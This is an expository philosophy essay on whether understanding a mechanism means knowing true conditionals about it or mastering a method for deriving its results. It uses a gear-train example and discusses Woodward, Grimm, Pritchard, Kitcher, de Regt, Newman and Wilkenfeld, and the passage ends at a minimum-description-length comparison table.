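# What it means to understand how a mechanism works: knowing true conditionals or mastering a method

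## What is a mechanism, and what are the two views of understanding one?

Someone who understands a mechanism, such as a lock, a living cell or a market, can say what it will do and why. Philosophers disagree about what this understanding is. One view is that the person knows many true claims about the mechanism, especially claims of the form "if this were so, that would happen". The other is that the person has mastered a method for working out what the mechanism does. People usually have both. A locksmith knows that a lock will not turn if one pin sits too high, and can also trace how the key moves each pin and whether the pins then let the cylinder turn. Much of the argument concerns odder cases in which one is present without the other, such as a pupil who has memorised the right answers or a printed table that pairs every input with its output.

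### Mechanisms

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives an early and much-quoted definition, developed for neurobiology and molecular biology. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting set-up to a finishing condition. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. When one nerve cell signals to another, for instance, the first cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its electrical state. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities; releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Organisation also matters, because the two cells have to be close together for the molecules to get across. Machamer and colleagues warned against thinking only of things that push and pull, but they left open whether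 their analysis extends to social mechanisms, so a market counts as a mechanism only on a somewhat wider reading than the one they argued for.

By "regular" they meant that a mechanism works always, or for the most part, in the same way under the same conditions. Some later writers dropped this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a "minimal" definition, which it credits to Stuart Glennan and others, that requires only that the parts' actions and interactions be responsible for some phenomenon. This definition includes mechanisms that work only once. There is good reason to keep the regularity requirement when discussing understanding, because a person can hardly say what a mechanism would do under given conditions unless it does much the same thing whenever those conditions hold. A mechanism's *result* is what it does or produces under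 given conditions, and a *conditional* is a claim of the form "if this were so, that would happen".

Regular mechanisms make many conditionals true. In an example from Machamer and colleagues about how proteins are made, if a particular base in the DNA were different and everything else ran as usual, the protein would bind more tightly. But they also picture a mechanism as a chain, A→B→C, in which each arrow stands for the activity by which one stage brings about the next. Someone who cannot say what activity an arrow stands for has a gap in the explanation. They hold that the continuity from stage to stage makes the connections intelligible. This leaves open what a person must know, or be able to do, to follow an arrow.

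### Kinds of understanding

The verb "understand" covers several states, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sorts by the sentences that ascribe them. John can understand *that* he needs to meet Harold at two o'clock, which is little more than knowing it. He can understand *why* the house burnt down. He can also understand a whole subject matter, such as politics or the presidency, which epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) call objectual understanding. The philosopher Stephen Grimm suggests that the object of this kind of understanding resembles a system whose parts depend on one another in various ways. A mechanism fits that description well, so "she understands the clock" has the grammar of objectual understanding. But most of the understanding it ascribes is explanatory, because she understands why or how certain things happen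 in the clock, while other people know only that they happen. An account of understanding also has to allow for a student who may know a lot from memorising textbook facts and still understand very little.

Work on mechanisms treats understanding *how* separately. Hubert (2024), in *Understanding Physics*, distinguishes two sorts of question. The answer to "what is it?" describes a thing's make-up, and the answer to "why did it happen?" gives an explanation. Each answer brings a kind of understanding, and a person can have one without the other. Understanding-how combines them, because the explanation is given in terms of the parts identified in the description. Hubert borrows an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which an old-fashioned watch, with springs and cogged wheels, is at first a black box to its owner. The owner then takes it apart and puts it back together, seeing how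 each part works in relation to the others.

Hubert calls understanding-how the deepest of the three because it answers more questions about the phenomenon. That reason alone seems insufficient, since a person could know what a watch consists of and, separately, that it runs slow because of the cold, without connecting the two. The watch example is convincing because the parts *explain* the behaviour, which Hubert's definition does require. He relies on the same requirement when he uses a comparison from Henk de Regt, another philosopher of science. De Regt argues that if an oracle gave exactly the same predictions as a good physical theory, scientists would still want a theory to give them insight into how the predictions come about. Hubert agrees about the oracle but finds de Regt's standard for understanding too easy to meet. By that standard, a physicist who can readily apply textbook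 quantum mechanics understands the phenomena, but Hubert thinks a theory can be that usable without specifying what the things it deals with are.

Understanding how a lock works differs from knowing how to pick or repair it. The latter is *knowledge-how*, knowledge of how to do something, and philosophers dispute whether it is ultimately a kind of knowledge that something is the case. A practised burglar might know how to pick a lock but be unable to say anything about its pins. However, working out what a lock will do is also something that some people know how to do, so knowledge-how is still relevant to understanding how the lock works.

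### A train of three gears

A small example makes the disagreement easier to see. Three gears stand in a row, each meshing with its neighbour. The first has 12 teeth, the second 36 and the third 18. Turn the first gear once clockwise. Twelve of its teeth pass the point of contact, and each pushes along one tooth of the second gear, which therefore makes 12/36, or a third, of a turn. It goes anticlockwise, because meshed gears turn in opposite directions. The second gear in turn pushes 12 teeth of the third, which makes 12/18, or two thirds, of a turn, and the direction flips again, back to clockwise. In one line:

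1 × (12/36) × (36/18) = 12/18 = 2/3 of a turn

The 36 cancels, so a middle gear with 24 teeth would not change the output. It would make half a turn instead of a third, but 12 of its teeth would still push 12 teeth of the last gear. (The axles would have to be closer together, since a gear with fewer teeth of the same size is smaller.) But adding a fourth gear between the second and the last would reverse the direction once more, so the last gear would make its two thirds of a turn anticlockwise.

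Now take two people who both answer questions about this train correctly. Nora has learnt a list of conditionals from a reliable engineer, and she knows each of them to be true:

- If the first gear makes one clockwise turn, the third makes two thirds of a turn clockwise.
- If the first gear makes one anticlockwise turn, the third makes two thirds of a turn anticlockwise.
- If the middle gear had 24 teeth, the third gear would turn exactly as it does now.
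- If there were a fourth gear between the second and the last, the last gear would turn the other way.

Piet has no list, so he works out each answer. He starts at the first gear and traces the motion from one gear to the next, counting teeth and reversing the direction at each contact, until he reaches the end of the row. When asked about the 24-tooth gear, he does this again with the new number. He and Nora give the same answer to every question on her list.

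*Gears in understanding*, an essay from the web forum LessWrong, shows why one might say that Piet understands the train and Nora has merely heard about it. In its similar case, a box hides all the gears except the first and the last. Joe looks inside and reports which way the last one turns. His report is evidence, and more reports like it would be better evidence, but anyone who can't see inside can still easily imagine the gear turning the other way. Once the lid is off, they can see that the number of gears determines the direction, so Joe's report is wrong if it conflicts with that number, however many people agree with him. The essay calls this tight constraint within a person's model "Gears", and one of its tests is whether the person could rederive a fact after forgetting it.

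But we may judge against Nora partly because her list is so short. If she also knew conditionals about the middle gear and about what each tooth does to the tooth it touches, it would be harder to name a fact about the train that Piet knows and she doesn't. Piet also relies on truths he presumably knows, such as that meshed gears turn in opposite directions. So one might suspect that the real difference between them is how much each knows, or think that no list, however long, amounts to what Piet does when he goes from one gear to the next.

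### The two accounts

On the *propositional account*, understanding a mechanism means knowing enough true claims about it, especially conditionals about its results. On the *mastery account*, it means having mastered a repeatable method for deriving those results from the mechanism's parts and starting conditions.

Few authors would use either of these descriptive labels for themselves. Writers on the subject mostly discuss knowledge and ability, and they often disagree about a slightly different question, whether understanding requires any mental ability that ordinary knowledge does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) lists Catherine Elgin, de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld among those who think it does. On their view, people who grasp how things are connected can do things that others cannot. For example, a car mechanic who understands engines can make sense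 of one she has never seen before and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the rest. Alison Hills and Grimm argue along similar lines. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa disagree that understanding requires a special ability. Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge already takes ability, since even knowing that a traffic light is red involves being able to tell when it is not. Sullivan and Khalifa need not hold that understanding a gear train is knowing a list like Nora's, and an author who speaks of abilities need not think that the ability consists in following a method.

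Throughout this literature, writers with quite different views use the word "grasp" for whatever relation to an explanation distinguishes understanding it from merely having it. The word is a useful placeholder, but an author who says that understanding is grasping an explanation has not yet said whether grasping is additional knowledge or an ability.

The usual way of testing for understanding does not separate the two accounts either. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) treats understanding as the cognitive skill of using knowledge, and proposes to test for it by asking people what would happen under hypothetical conditions. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) also counts good answers to what-if questions as a sign of understanding, along with accurate prediction and success on hard new cases, but it takes the understanding itself to be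 the mental organisation that makes a person's competence robust. This distinction matters for Nora and Piet because they would get equal marks on a test made up of questions on Nora's list, and the two accounts would still have to settle whether they understand equally well.

### A short history

The question is old, though philosophers often did not ask it in these terms. Translators have commonly rendered the Greek *episteme*, the root of "epistemology", as "knowledge", but from around 1980 scholars such as Myles Burnyeat and Julia Annas argued for "understanding" instead. A person can know that it is raining just by looking, while knowing almost nothing else about rain, whereas *episteme* in Plato and Aristotle is hard to get and forms a connected system. For Aristotle it includes grasping a thing's cause. Still, Salmieri, Bronstein and colleagues (2013) note that neither "science" nor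 "knowledge" nor "understanding" is an ideal translation. Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, took the most important strand in the same Greek texts to be the idea that understanding represents the world in a form other than propositions, for example in pictures or diagrams. She counted automobiles among the things that people understand in this way. It is uncertain why later philosophers turned to knowledge of single propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two possible causes: the rise of scepticism in the Hellenistic period, and the European wars of religion, when it became urgent to tell good claims to knowledge from bad ones.

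The main figure on this question in twentieth-century philosophy of science is Carl Hempel, who analysed a scientific explanation as an argument, with laws and particular facts as its premises and the event as its conclusion. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), he treated whether anybody finds such an argument comprehensible as a psychological or pragmatic matter, not part of its logic. He distrusted the sense of being at home with a phenomenon, which a bad explanation can produce as easily as a good one, and he wrote that "familiarity breeds content, but no insight". *Hempel on scientific understanding* (Hu 2021) shows that readers go too far when they conclude, as they often have, that he had no use for understanding. He wrote repeatedly that scientific explanation aims at understanding, by which he meant seeing the event as an instance of a general pattern and so having reason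 to expect it. Still, Friedman (1974) objected that requiring the event to follow from the premises does not identify what makes an explanation render the world more intelligible. Interest in understanding revived towards the end of the century. Elgin argued that science and art often aim at understanding more than at knowledge, Zagzebski urged epistemologists to stop attending to knowledge alone, and Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding has a distinctive value that knowledge lacks. De Regt responded to Hempel's worry by distinguishing the feeling of understanding from understanding itself and arguing that a person can have either without the other. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) also offered a criterion for when a theory is intelligible, one that depends on context and can change over time. In de Regt's later wording, scientists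 find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For the gear train, this would mean seeing at once that an extra gear reverses the output, before counting any teeth.

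## Does understanding a mechanism consist in knowing true conditionals about it?

Many true conditionals don't explain how anything works. For instance, if a man has yellow fingers, he is more likely to have a cough. This is true because smoking causes both, and scrubbing his fingers would not relieve the cough. So anyone who thinks that understanding a mechanism is knowing conditionals about it has to say which conditionals matter, and the usual answer comes from the philosopher of science James Woodward.

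In *Mechanisms revisited*, Woodward (2011) counts one thing as causally relevant to another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second or its probability. An *intervention* is a change made to one part of a system from outside, to see what else changes. As in an ideal experiment, nothing else that affects the result may change along with it. Scrubbing the man's fingers is an intervention on their colour, but giving up smoking is not, even if his fingers turn pale again, because it helps the cough by another route. In the earlier gear train, replacing the 12-tooth gear at the start with a 24-tooth one is an intervention that doubles the output from two thirds of a turn to four thirds.

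This test is easy to pass, as Woodward admits, because it requires only that some interventions make some difference in some circumstances. A function, Y = F(X, Z), is more informative. It gives the value Y would take for each setting of X and the other variables, Z, so it covers a great many conditionals.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward held that explanations answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski applied this idea to understanding. Siegel reports in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* that, on their view, the number and precision of a person's correct what-if inferences determine how much that person understands. Their wording doesn't fit neatly with either the propositional or the mastery account, because they speak of an ability to make inferences but base that ability on a body of knowledge.

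### Understanding as a kind of knowledge

The propositional account also requires that understanding be a kind of knowledge. Several epistemologists had denied this before Grimm defended it in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006). He sided with philosophers of science such as Peter Lipton, who held that understanding is simply more knowledge, namely knowledge of causes. But Grimm thought that to understand the tides, a person must grasp how they depend on the moon, as well as assent to the claim that the moon's gravity causes them. Following Woodward, he suggested that this grasp is an ability to answer what-if questions.

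Grimm later moved further from the propositional account. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2014 that understanding is non-propositional knowledge of causes, or of whatever else a thing depends on. In his view, the mind grasps how a change in one thing would lead to a change in another, and only then assents to a proposition that describes the connection. He modeled this on how people see that a necessary truth could not have been false. The epistemologist Duncan Pritchard objected that people see necessary truths by reason alone, and nobody finds out what causes what that way.

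Three other philosophers also connect understanding with knowledge. Paulina Sliwa comes closest to the plain propositional account, since she holds that propositional knowledge is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. Kareem Khalifa treats knowledge of a good and correct explanation as an ideal, and measures people's understanding by how close they come to having the benefits of that knowledge. Christoph Kelp holds that the best possible understanding of a whole phenomenon is complete and "well-connected" knowledge of it. Knowledge is well-connected when a person's beliefs are based on one another in a way that reflects their knowledge of what explains and supports what.

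Kelp also argues that understanding doesn't require doing anything. He imagines a being that knows everything, including which propositions follow from which, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. He thinks this being surely understands everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his opponents will deny this because they already doubt that knowing propositions is enough for understanding. The example seems to show what Kelp's view implies without giving them much reason to accept it.

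### Results only, or every part as well?

Every conditional on Nora's list was about the last gear. One problem with such a list is that someone can accept everything on it and still be seriously mistaken about how gears work. Suppose someone believes that meshed gears turn the same way. He will say that the third gear turns clockwise when the first does, and he will be right, because the two reversals he has missed cancel out. If asked about the second gear, he would wrongly say that it turns clockwise too.

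Woodward's own example is aspirin. People knew that it relieves headaches long before anyone knew how. Injuries and headaches make the body produce prostaglandins, substances that cause swelling and help to signal pain. Two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, make prostaglandins from an acid that has to pass through a tunnel in the enzyme, and aspirin blocks the tunnel. Woodward thinks that much of what people gained by learning this was more what-if information about the links between taking aspirin and feeling less pain. For example, if something other than aspirin removed the prostaglandins, the pain would lessen too. And since the prostaglandins made by COX-1 help to protect the stomach lining, a drug that blocked only COX-2 might relieve pain without upsetting the stomach.

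The philosopher Jonathan Waskan thinks that describing a mechanism means saying what actually happens between cause and effect, without reference to what would happen otherwise. Woodward replies with a billiards example. Chalk on the tip of a cue rubs off on the cue ball, and some of it passes to the eight ball, which drops into the pocket. An unbroken physical process connects the chalk to the falling ball, but the chalk made no difference to whether the ball fell. To know what mattered about the stroke, one has to know what would have happened if it had been different. Woodward grants that mechanisms depend on parts being in the right places at the right times, so a good set of conditionals has to include where and when things happen.

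He adds that the links inside a mechanism are often more stable than the overall relation, meaning they keep holding when other conditions change. In the gear example, if we insert a fourth gear before the last one, the last gear no longer turns clockwise, but each gear still turns its neighbour the opposite way.

However, Siegel uses a story from David Lewis to show that understanding depends on more than how many conditionals a person knows. Lewis writes a letter of recommendation for someone, who gets a job at Cornell because of it, meets a partner there, and eventually has grandchildren. Siegel compares two accounts of why those grandchildren exist. The first gives the steps just listed. The second says that the letter caused the grandchildren to exist, and adds that Lewis was impressed by the candidate's dissertation, that the letter went by post, and that a member of the hiring committee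 admired Lewis. Siegel thinks that both accounts answer the same number of what-if questions, but a reader with no other information understands the outcome only from the first. He concludes that understanding also requires a particular state of mind, the one people are in when they see how events in a story bear on its ending.

A defender of conditionals can answer more simply that the extra facts in the second account all concern events up to the hiring. Unlike the first account, it therefore doesn't cover what would have happened if the candidate had taken the job and never met the partner. That explanation of the case seems right to me, but it means giving up Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's count as a measure of understanding.

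### Truth, error and degrees

The propositional account explains mistakes well. Grimm describes someone who finds the refrigerator dark and warm, sees that it is unplugged, and thinks he understands why it stopped. In fact a short circuit broke it, and somebody then pulled the plug for fear of fire. He feels just as he would if he were right, but he does not understand. On the propositional account, his mistake is that he falsely believes the refrigerator would be running if it had stayed plugged in.

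Requiring every belief to be true would be too strict, since experts also have false beliefs about their subjects. Kvanvig's compromise is that the central beliefs must be true but peripheral ones may be false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has said what makes a belief central. For mechanisms, a fairly natural answer is that a belief is more central the more conditionals someone would get wrong if that belief were false. Someone who thinks the middle gear is brass when it is steel will get hardly any wrong, while someone who thinks meshed gears turn the same way will get the direction of every second gear in the row wrong.

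Some philosophers argue that understanding cannot be knowledge because understanding comes in degrees, whereas a person either knows a fact or doesn't. One reply is that a person can know more or fewer of the relevant facts. Dellsén holds in *Beyond Explanation* that how well a person understands something depends on how accurate and comprehensive their model of its dependence relations is. The model may be a set of propositions. It also records what does *not* depend on what, so knowing that the middle gear's tooth count doesn't affect the output is part of understanding the gear train.

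Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives a formal logic for comparing how well people understand why something is so. A person understands this at level *n* if they know that it is so and have a single explanation, of grade *n* or higher, that holds in every situation they cannot rule out. Level 1 is knowing why, level 2 is everyday understanding, and ideal understanding requires every finite level. Anna understands a fact better than Ben does if Ben knows the fact and Anna reaches a higher level. Someone who cannot tell whether lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line started a forest fire can still give a single explanation that fits every possibility, "one of these did", but in Wei's logic combining explanations with "or" lowers their grade.

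Every level in this logic implies knowledge of the fact, so the existence of degrees does not by itself separate understanding from knowledge. Wei nevertheless thinks that understanding is more than knowledge. The logic keeps the grades in order once somebody has assigned them, but it leaves open what makes one explanation deserve a higher grade than another.

### The lookup table and the general conditional

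Suppose each gear in a row can have any of ten tooth counts. There are then 1,000 possible trains of three gears and 10,000 of four. An engineer could print a *lookup table*, which lists the result for each of these trains without explaining how the train produces it. The table itself neither knows nor understands anything, but imagine a woman who has memorized all 11,000 rows. She knows far more conditionals about gear trains than most mechanics have ever considered. But she has no answer for a train of five gears, and she seems to understand gear trains less well than the mechanics do.

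She also cannot say why the middle gear makes no difference, though she might notice that it doesn't. The 1,000 rows for three gears contain only 100 pairings of first and last gear, and each pairing appears ten times with the same result. This fits an idea Wei takes from other writers, that understanding involves a compact representation from which one can recover the facts, rather than a long stored list of them.

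The natural reply is that she has learnt the wrong conditionals. A single general one does the work of the whole table. Take a row of *n* gears, each on its own axle, with T₁ teeth on the first and Tₙ on the last. If the first gear makes some number of turns, the last makes T₁/Tₙ times as many, in the same direction if *n* is odd and in the opposite direction if *n* is even. Counting clockwise turns as positive:

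turns of the last gear = (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × (T₁/Tₙ) × turns of the first gear

This entails all 11,000 rows and the 100,000 for five gears, so the propositional account doesn't have to equate understanding with having a long list.

But people can memorise a formula too. A pupil might know this one and have no idea why the middle gears drop out of it. The defender can then add a conditional about each point of contact: if one gear makes some number of turns, the next makes Tᵢ/Tᵢ₊₁ times as many, the other way. Multiplying along the row gives

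(T₁/T₂) × (T₂/T₃) × … × (Tₙ₋₁/Tₙ) = T₁/Tₙ

The tooth counts of the middle gears all cancel, as the 36 did in the three-gear train, and the *n* − 1 contacts produce *n* − 1 reversals. The conditional about contacts also holds for more arrangements of gears. Suppose the middle axle carries two gears fixed together, one with 36 teeth that meets the first gear and one with 24 that meets the last. The formula for a simple row still gives two thirds of a turn, but multiplying the ratios at each contact gives the correct answer, 12/36 × 24/18 = 4/9 of a turn.

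The best version of the propositional account therefore requires knowing general conditionals about the parts and knowing that the results follow from them. Whether this is enough depends on whether a person who learns all of it from someone else understands the mechanism.

### The child and the faulty wiring

In a well-known example from Pritchard, a house burns down because of faulty wiring, and a father who understands why tells his young son the cause. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, quotes Pritchard's verdict that the boy knows why the house burned down, since he knows that faulty wiring caused it, but doesn't understand why, since he has no conception of how faulty wiring might start a fire.

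Sliwa denies that the boy can know why the fire happened without understanding why. If he has no idea what faulty wiring is, he knows only that something the grown-ups call "faulty wiring" caused the fire. For all he knows, it could be a lightning strike or somebody with a match. If he knows more than that, he already understands a little. Grimm argued similarly in 2014 that nobody can believe a "because" claim without some grasp that a change in the cause would make a difference to the effect. A child without that grasp believes something else, such as that whatever the fire chief said is true.

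Lawler, in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, thinks these replies miss the point. The boy may know roughly what faulty wiring is, and even that the house would have survived with sound wiring, and still be unable to answer "What does the wiring have to do with it?" She also doubts that knowing a cause requires knowing what would have happened without it. If Anne and Bob shoot Carl at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, he died because Anne shot him, but he would have died even if she hadn't.

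That last example is awkward for anyone who relies on simple conditionals, but not for Woodward's test, which requires only that an intervention make a difference in some circumstances. If Bob doesn't shoot, whether Carl lives depends on whether Anne shoots.

Lawler calls the boy's knowledge why *shallow*. The boy lacks information about the facts or principles that connect the cause with the effect, for example that the wiring gave off sparks, that the sparks set the wooden walls alight and that nobody put out the flames. His father could tell him this too. So Pritchard's case is evidence against the idea that understanding is knowing a single "because", but it is not evidence against the propositional account, which has always required knowing *enough* true claims.

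Grimm's own example is more troublesome. The gauges in his 1991 Volkswagen go dead, and a mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He believes her but doesn't see how a bad switch could have that effect. He compares his situation to that of a pupil whose teacher explains a mathematical proof step by step. The pupil can accept each step on trust, including the claim that a particular step is the key to the proof, and still fail to see how the theorem depends on that step. Giving the pupil more statements to accept does not guarantee that he will see it.

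Perhaps Lawler and Grimm are both right, about different cases. The boy already knows that sparks are hot and that wood burns, so a couple of sentences may be all he needs, whereas the pupil has to put the steps together for himself. Grimm says that some beliefs are richer than others. Someone can accept that 2 + 2 = 4 because a teacher said so, or can see that it must be true, and on his view both are beliefs in the same proposition. This lets him keep calling understanding a kind of knowledge. But it also means we can no longer tell whether someone understands from a list of the propositions they know.

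### Lucky understanding

Kvanvig imagines someone who reads an accurate book on why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America, when most other books on the subject, any of which she might easily have picked up, are full of errors. Many philosophers would say that she doesn't know what the book taught her, because she was right by luck. Kvanvig thinks that she still understands it, and concludes that understanding is not a kind of knowledge. Hills agrees, and gives the example of a pupil who happens to get the only accurate history textbook in the class.

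Pritchard accepts some of this. Suppose you ask someone why your house burned down and happen to pick the only real fire officer among impostors in costume, who would all have told you something false. Pritchard says you would understand why the house burned down but not know why. If you instead asked an impostor who happened to guess right, you would neither know nor understand.

Grimm agrees about the impostor but argues that knowledge and understanding always go together. When the source itself is bad, such as a writer who invents claims about the Comanches that turn out to be true, the reader gains neither. When the source is good but surrounded by bad ones, people often say the reader has both. Grimm borrows John Hawthorne's case of six children who are each given a different book, only one of which names the right capital of Austria. When asked which child knows the capital, people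 pick the one whose book said Vienna. But if a reader has already believed twenty books full of lies, we become less willing to say that she knows what the one good book taught her, and equally less willing to say that she understands it. Khalifa also holds that the luck that rules out knowledge rules out understanding.

In another of Grimm's cases, Becky sees a blacksmith's hammer hit a chestnut on an anvil and shatter it. The blacksmith usually heats the anvil so that the chestnuts burst by themselves, and times his hammer to match. This time the anvil is cold, so Becky is right that the hammer shattered the chestnut, but on almost any other occasion she would have been wrong. Grimm says that she neither knows nor understands why the chestnut shattered. Hannon describes a 2018 study in which Daniel Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo gave people one of four versions of this story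 and asked them to rate either Becky's knowledge or her understanding. The two ratings did not differ significantly in any version. This supports Grimm's claim that knowledge and understanding go together, but it gives little support to his verdict on Becky, because luck made only a minimal difference to either rating.

In another of Hills's cases, a pupil correctly works out why Napoleon was a great general and then ignores a trusted teacher who denies that he was one. Hills says the pupil understands why Napoleon was a great general but doesn't know why. Hannon does not share this intuition, and points out that even Hills admits that "you understand why, but you do not know why" sounds wrong.

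On balance the evidence favours Grimm, but the dispute matters less than its length suggests. If Kvanvig and Hills were right, a defender of the propositional account could require true belief instead of knowledge and keep the same conditionals. If Nora's engineer were the only honest one in a firm of liars, it might be unclear whether Nora knows that the claims on her list are true, but this would not change how well she could explain why the middle gear makes no difference.

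## Is it a matter of mastering a method for working out what happens?

Piet, who worked out every answer about the gear train for himself, can also work out answers about one he has never seen. On the mastery account, his understanding consists in his command of the method that lets him do this. Several philosophers hold similar views, but they disagree about how much a person must be able to do and which methods count.

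### Patterns of derivation

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher formulated the idea of a reusable method most exactly. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, he agrees with Hempel that an ideal explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes what is to be explained. Hempel seems to have identified an argument by its premises and conclusion alone, but Kitcher includes every step in between, because an explanation should show how the premises lead to the conclusion.

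Many derivations share a form, which Kitcher calls an argument pattern. It has three parts: a schematic argument, which is a series of sentences with letters in place of some of the words; filling instructions, which fix what can replace each letter; and a classification, which marks some sentences as premises and shows how the others follow from them. For gears, the schematic argument could be:

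- Gear A makes x turns in direction d.
- Gear A has S teeth and meshes with gear B, which has T teeth.
- So gear B makes x × S/T turns in the direction opposite to d.

Piet uses this pattern once for each point of contact, so a row of 40 gears takes 39 uses. The conclusion of each use becomes the first premise of the next.

Kitcher thinks science advances understanding by deriving descriptions of many phenomena from the same few patterns. A set of patterns unifies our beliefs better if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and its patterns are more *stringent*, meaning they place tighter restrictions on the arguments that fit them. Without the stringency requirement, the single pattern "P, therefore P" would unify our beliefs better than science does, since it yields every truth. Kitcher also expects people to use a pattern wherever it applies. Someone who accepts a derivation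 of the path of Mars as an explanation, but rejects the same sort of derivation for Venus, has incoherent views about explanation.

Kitcher's theory is about what makes a derivation explanatory, and he makes few claims in it about how people think. He says that hardly anyone could state the patterns that scientists rely on, and that people absorb most of their views about causes from their community. So he supplies a good notion of a method but doesn't claim that an individual understands a mechanism by mastering one.

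### How much must a person be able to do?

Hills holds that an individual who understands why something is so has "cognitive control" over the fact and the reason for it, which consists of six abilities. Suppose the third gear turns clockwise because the motion reverses twice on the way. A person who understands this can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. Given the reason, she can conclude that the gear turns clockwise, and given the fact, she can supply the reason. She can also do both for similar cases. If she hears that the motion reverses three times, she can conclude that the last gear turns anticlockwise, and if she sees the last of four gears turn anticlockwise, she can say why. Hills leaves open whether a single method underlies all six abilities, so her account supports the view that understanding is an ability more than the view that it is mastery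 of a method.

De Regt makes understanding a skill in using theories. His test, as the first section described, is whether scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A gas in a closed container is a good example. Heating the gas makes its molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. It takes no numbers to see this. The exact version is part of a longer derivation that the philosopher Mark Newman uses as an example. Newman (2013), in *Refining the Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, considers a molecule of mass m that moves at speed v between two opposite walls of a box of length L. Each time it hits one particular wall its momentum changes by 2mv, and it returns to that wall after 2L/v seconds. The average force on the wall is the change in momentum divided by the time:

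2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L

So doubling the speed quadruples the force. The rough reasoning already explains why, because each hit is twice as hard and there are twice as many hits.

De Regt also thinks that a person must be able to construct explanations. A student may have memorised Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a moving fluid to its pressure, and still be unable to use it to explain how a jet flies. Newman (2012) replies in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* that this requirement is too strict. He can follow NASA's explanation of lift, in which the wings turn the flow of air and the air pushes back. He also knows what it means to add up the pressure over the whole surface of the aircraft, but he couldn't do the calculation himself. He thinks it would be absurd to conclude that he doesn't understand at all why planes stay up.

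Newman realises that de Regt asks only for qualitative consequences, but he thinks that seeing that a faster plane gets more lift is popular-level knowledge and falls short of scientific understanding. He seems to underrate this kind of insight. He writes that lift increases linearly with speed, but other things being equal, it increases roughly with the square of the speed, for much the same reason as the force of the molecules on the wall does. A faster wing meets more air each second and also pushes it harder. Someone who can see this without a calculation has understood something about flight that is easy to miss.

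In *EMU and inference* (2013), Newman imagines that his four-year-old daughter memorises an explanation of flight in terms of the pressure above and below the wing. She knows what the words mean and believes her father, but she has no answer when he asks how a hang-glider stays up. Newman says she knows the explanation without understanding it. His philosophy students see that the hang-glider works on the same principle, and he says they do understand the explanation, though they can't work out what would happen if the plane's wings had twice the area. A few students who have taken more physics can work that out too, but Newman says understanding doesn't require this ability to solve problems.

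On Newman's view, people understand an explanation when they make the right inferences from each part of it to the next, including inferences about *why* the cause has its effect. They need not be able to apply what they have learnt to new situations. But the hang-glider Newman uses to distinguish his students from his daughter is a new situation, so even his more modest requirement seems to include some ability to go beyond the case one was taught.

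### A small kernel and a way to regenerate the rest

Piet can also be described as someone who can work out a lot from a little. Daniel Wilkenfeld, who co-wrote the study about Becky and the chestnut, bases an account of understanding on this ability in *Understanding as Compression*. He notes that just before an exam, his logic students may be able to recite more facts about logic than he can, such as a proof of twenty or thirty steps that he never memorised. He doesn't need to memorise it, because he can rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules. According to Wilkenfeld, to understand something *is* to have a small stored representation of it, which he calls a kernel, and a process for generating the rest. One person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation.

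Markets fit this description well. Wilkenfeld can use a few principles about supply and demand to say with some confidence what will happen to the price of oil when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast, although he has stored very little information about the structure of the economy.

Wilkenfeld's main example is a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire soundness proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. A system of logic is sound if its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The system in the exam had a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". Wilkenfeld says that if the student had forgotten even a fairly trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. A seasoned logician remembers that the proof goes by induction on the length of a derivation. She has to show that the shortest derivations never lead from true premises to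 a false conclusion, and that if this holds for all derivations up to some length, it still holds after one more step by any of the rules. If she also remembers the rules and what the connective means, she can write out the proof, probably in different words each time.

To make compression precise, Wilkenfeld borrows the principle of *minimum description length* from Peter Grünwald, who works on statistics and machine learning. In its simpler form, the principle favours the hypothesis H that gives the smallest total for

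L(H) + L(D | H)

Here L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of the description of the data D given the hypothesis. A very simple hypothesis may leave most of the data to be written out, while a very elaborate one is itself long.

The earlier table of 11,000 gear trains shows how this works. If the first gear always makes one clockwise turn and the trains come in a fixed order, we need to write down only the results. Each result takes five characters, such as +0.67 for two thirds of a turn clockwise. One rule gives only the direction, plus for three gears and minus for four. A better rule, the general formula for a row of gears, also gives the size of the turn. The lengths of the two rules are rough guesses, but their exact values don't matter.

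| Hypothesis | Length of hypothesis | Length of data given hypothesis | Total characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: write out every result | 0 | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Rule for direction only | 50 | 44,000 | 44,050 |
| Rule for direction and size | 100 | 0 | 100 |

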